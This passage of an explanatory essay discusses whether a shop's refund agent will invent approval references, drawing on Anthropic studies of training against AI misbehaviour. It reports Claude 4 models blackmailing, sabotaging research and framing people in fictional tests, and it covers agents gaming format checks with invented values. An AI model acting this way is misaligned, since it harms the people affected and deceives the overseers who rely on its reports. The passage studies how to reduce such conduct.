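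Where the shop can't avoid relying on the agent's word, it needs an agent that tells the truth even in situations its training didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why*, an Anthropic study by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), examines this problem using older failures. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to reach a goal. The researchers think the main cause was a gap in training. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools, and good behavior in chats didn't fully carry over to agents. A model could also be honest in conversation and still put a false value in a form.

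Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in scenarios like the tests reduced its rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%. But training on test-like scenarios made little difference in the researchers' separate audits, which covered other kinds of misbehavior.

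A quite different set of examples, in which the model gave careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked as well on the tests with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model used no tools in these examples and was not tempted itself. Models trained on them also did better on the audits. In other experiments, the researchers trained models on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

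For the refund agent, this suggests that thousands of practice refunds with a missing reference might teach it little more than to leave that one field blank. Training it to understand why a supervisor's approval matters should be more likely to carry over to a warranty claim or a password. However, Kutasov and colleagues didn't test invented inputs, and they don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to game its rewards in practice tasks that encourage it. If the agent learned to invent references because a format check kept rewarding them, its developer has to fix the practice tasks.

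In a later Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not trained against, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers. But the agents needed a benchmark to measure their progress, and nobody has published one for invented approvals. Anthropic adds that the study didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, where a habit of gaming checks could develop.

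*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) gives a more pessimistic view from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He is judging many efforts broadly, while Kutasov and colleagues describe the methods that worked best on one family of failures, so both can be right. A shop that buys a model can't easily tell which description fits how the model treats the shop's refund form.

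A simple lookup would stop more invented approval references than even very successful training. Suppose training cut the rate at which the agent invents a reference from 2% to 0.02%. In 100,000 cases without an approval, the agent would still invent 20 references, and a format check would accept all of them. Without the training, the agent would invent 2,000, but a lookup would stop all but about four, as long as the agent guessed at random. The shop can't look up a statement that no record can confirm, so even after the same training, 20 false statements would go through.
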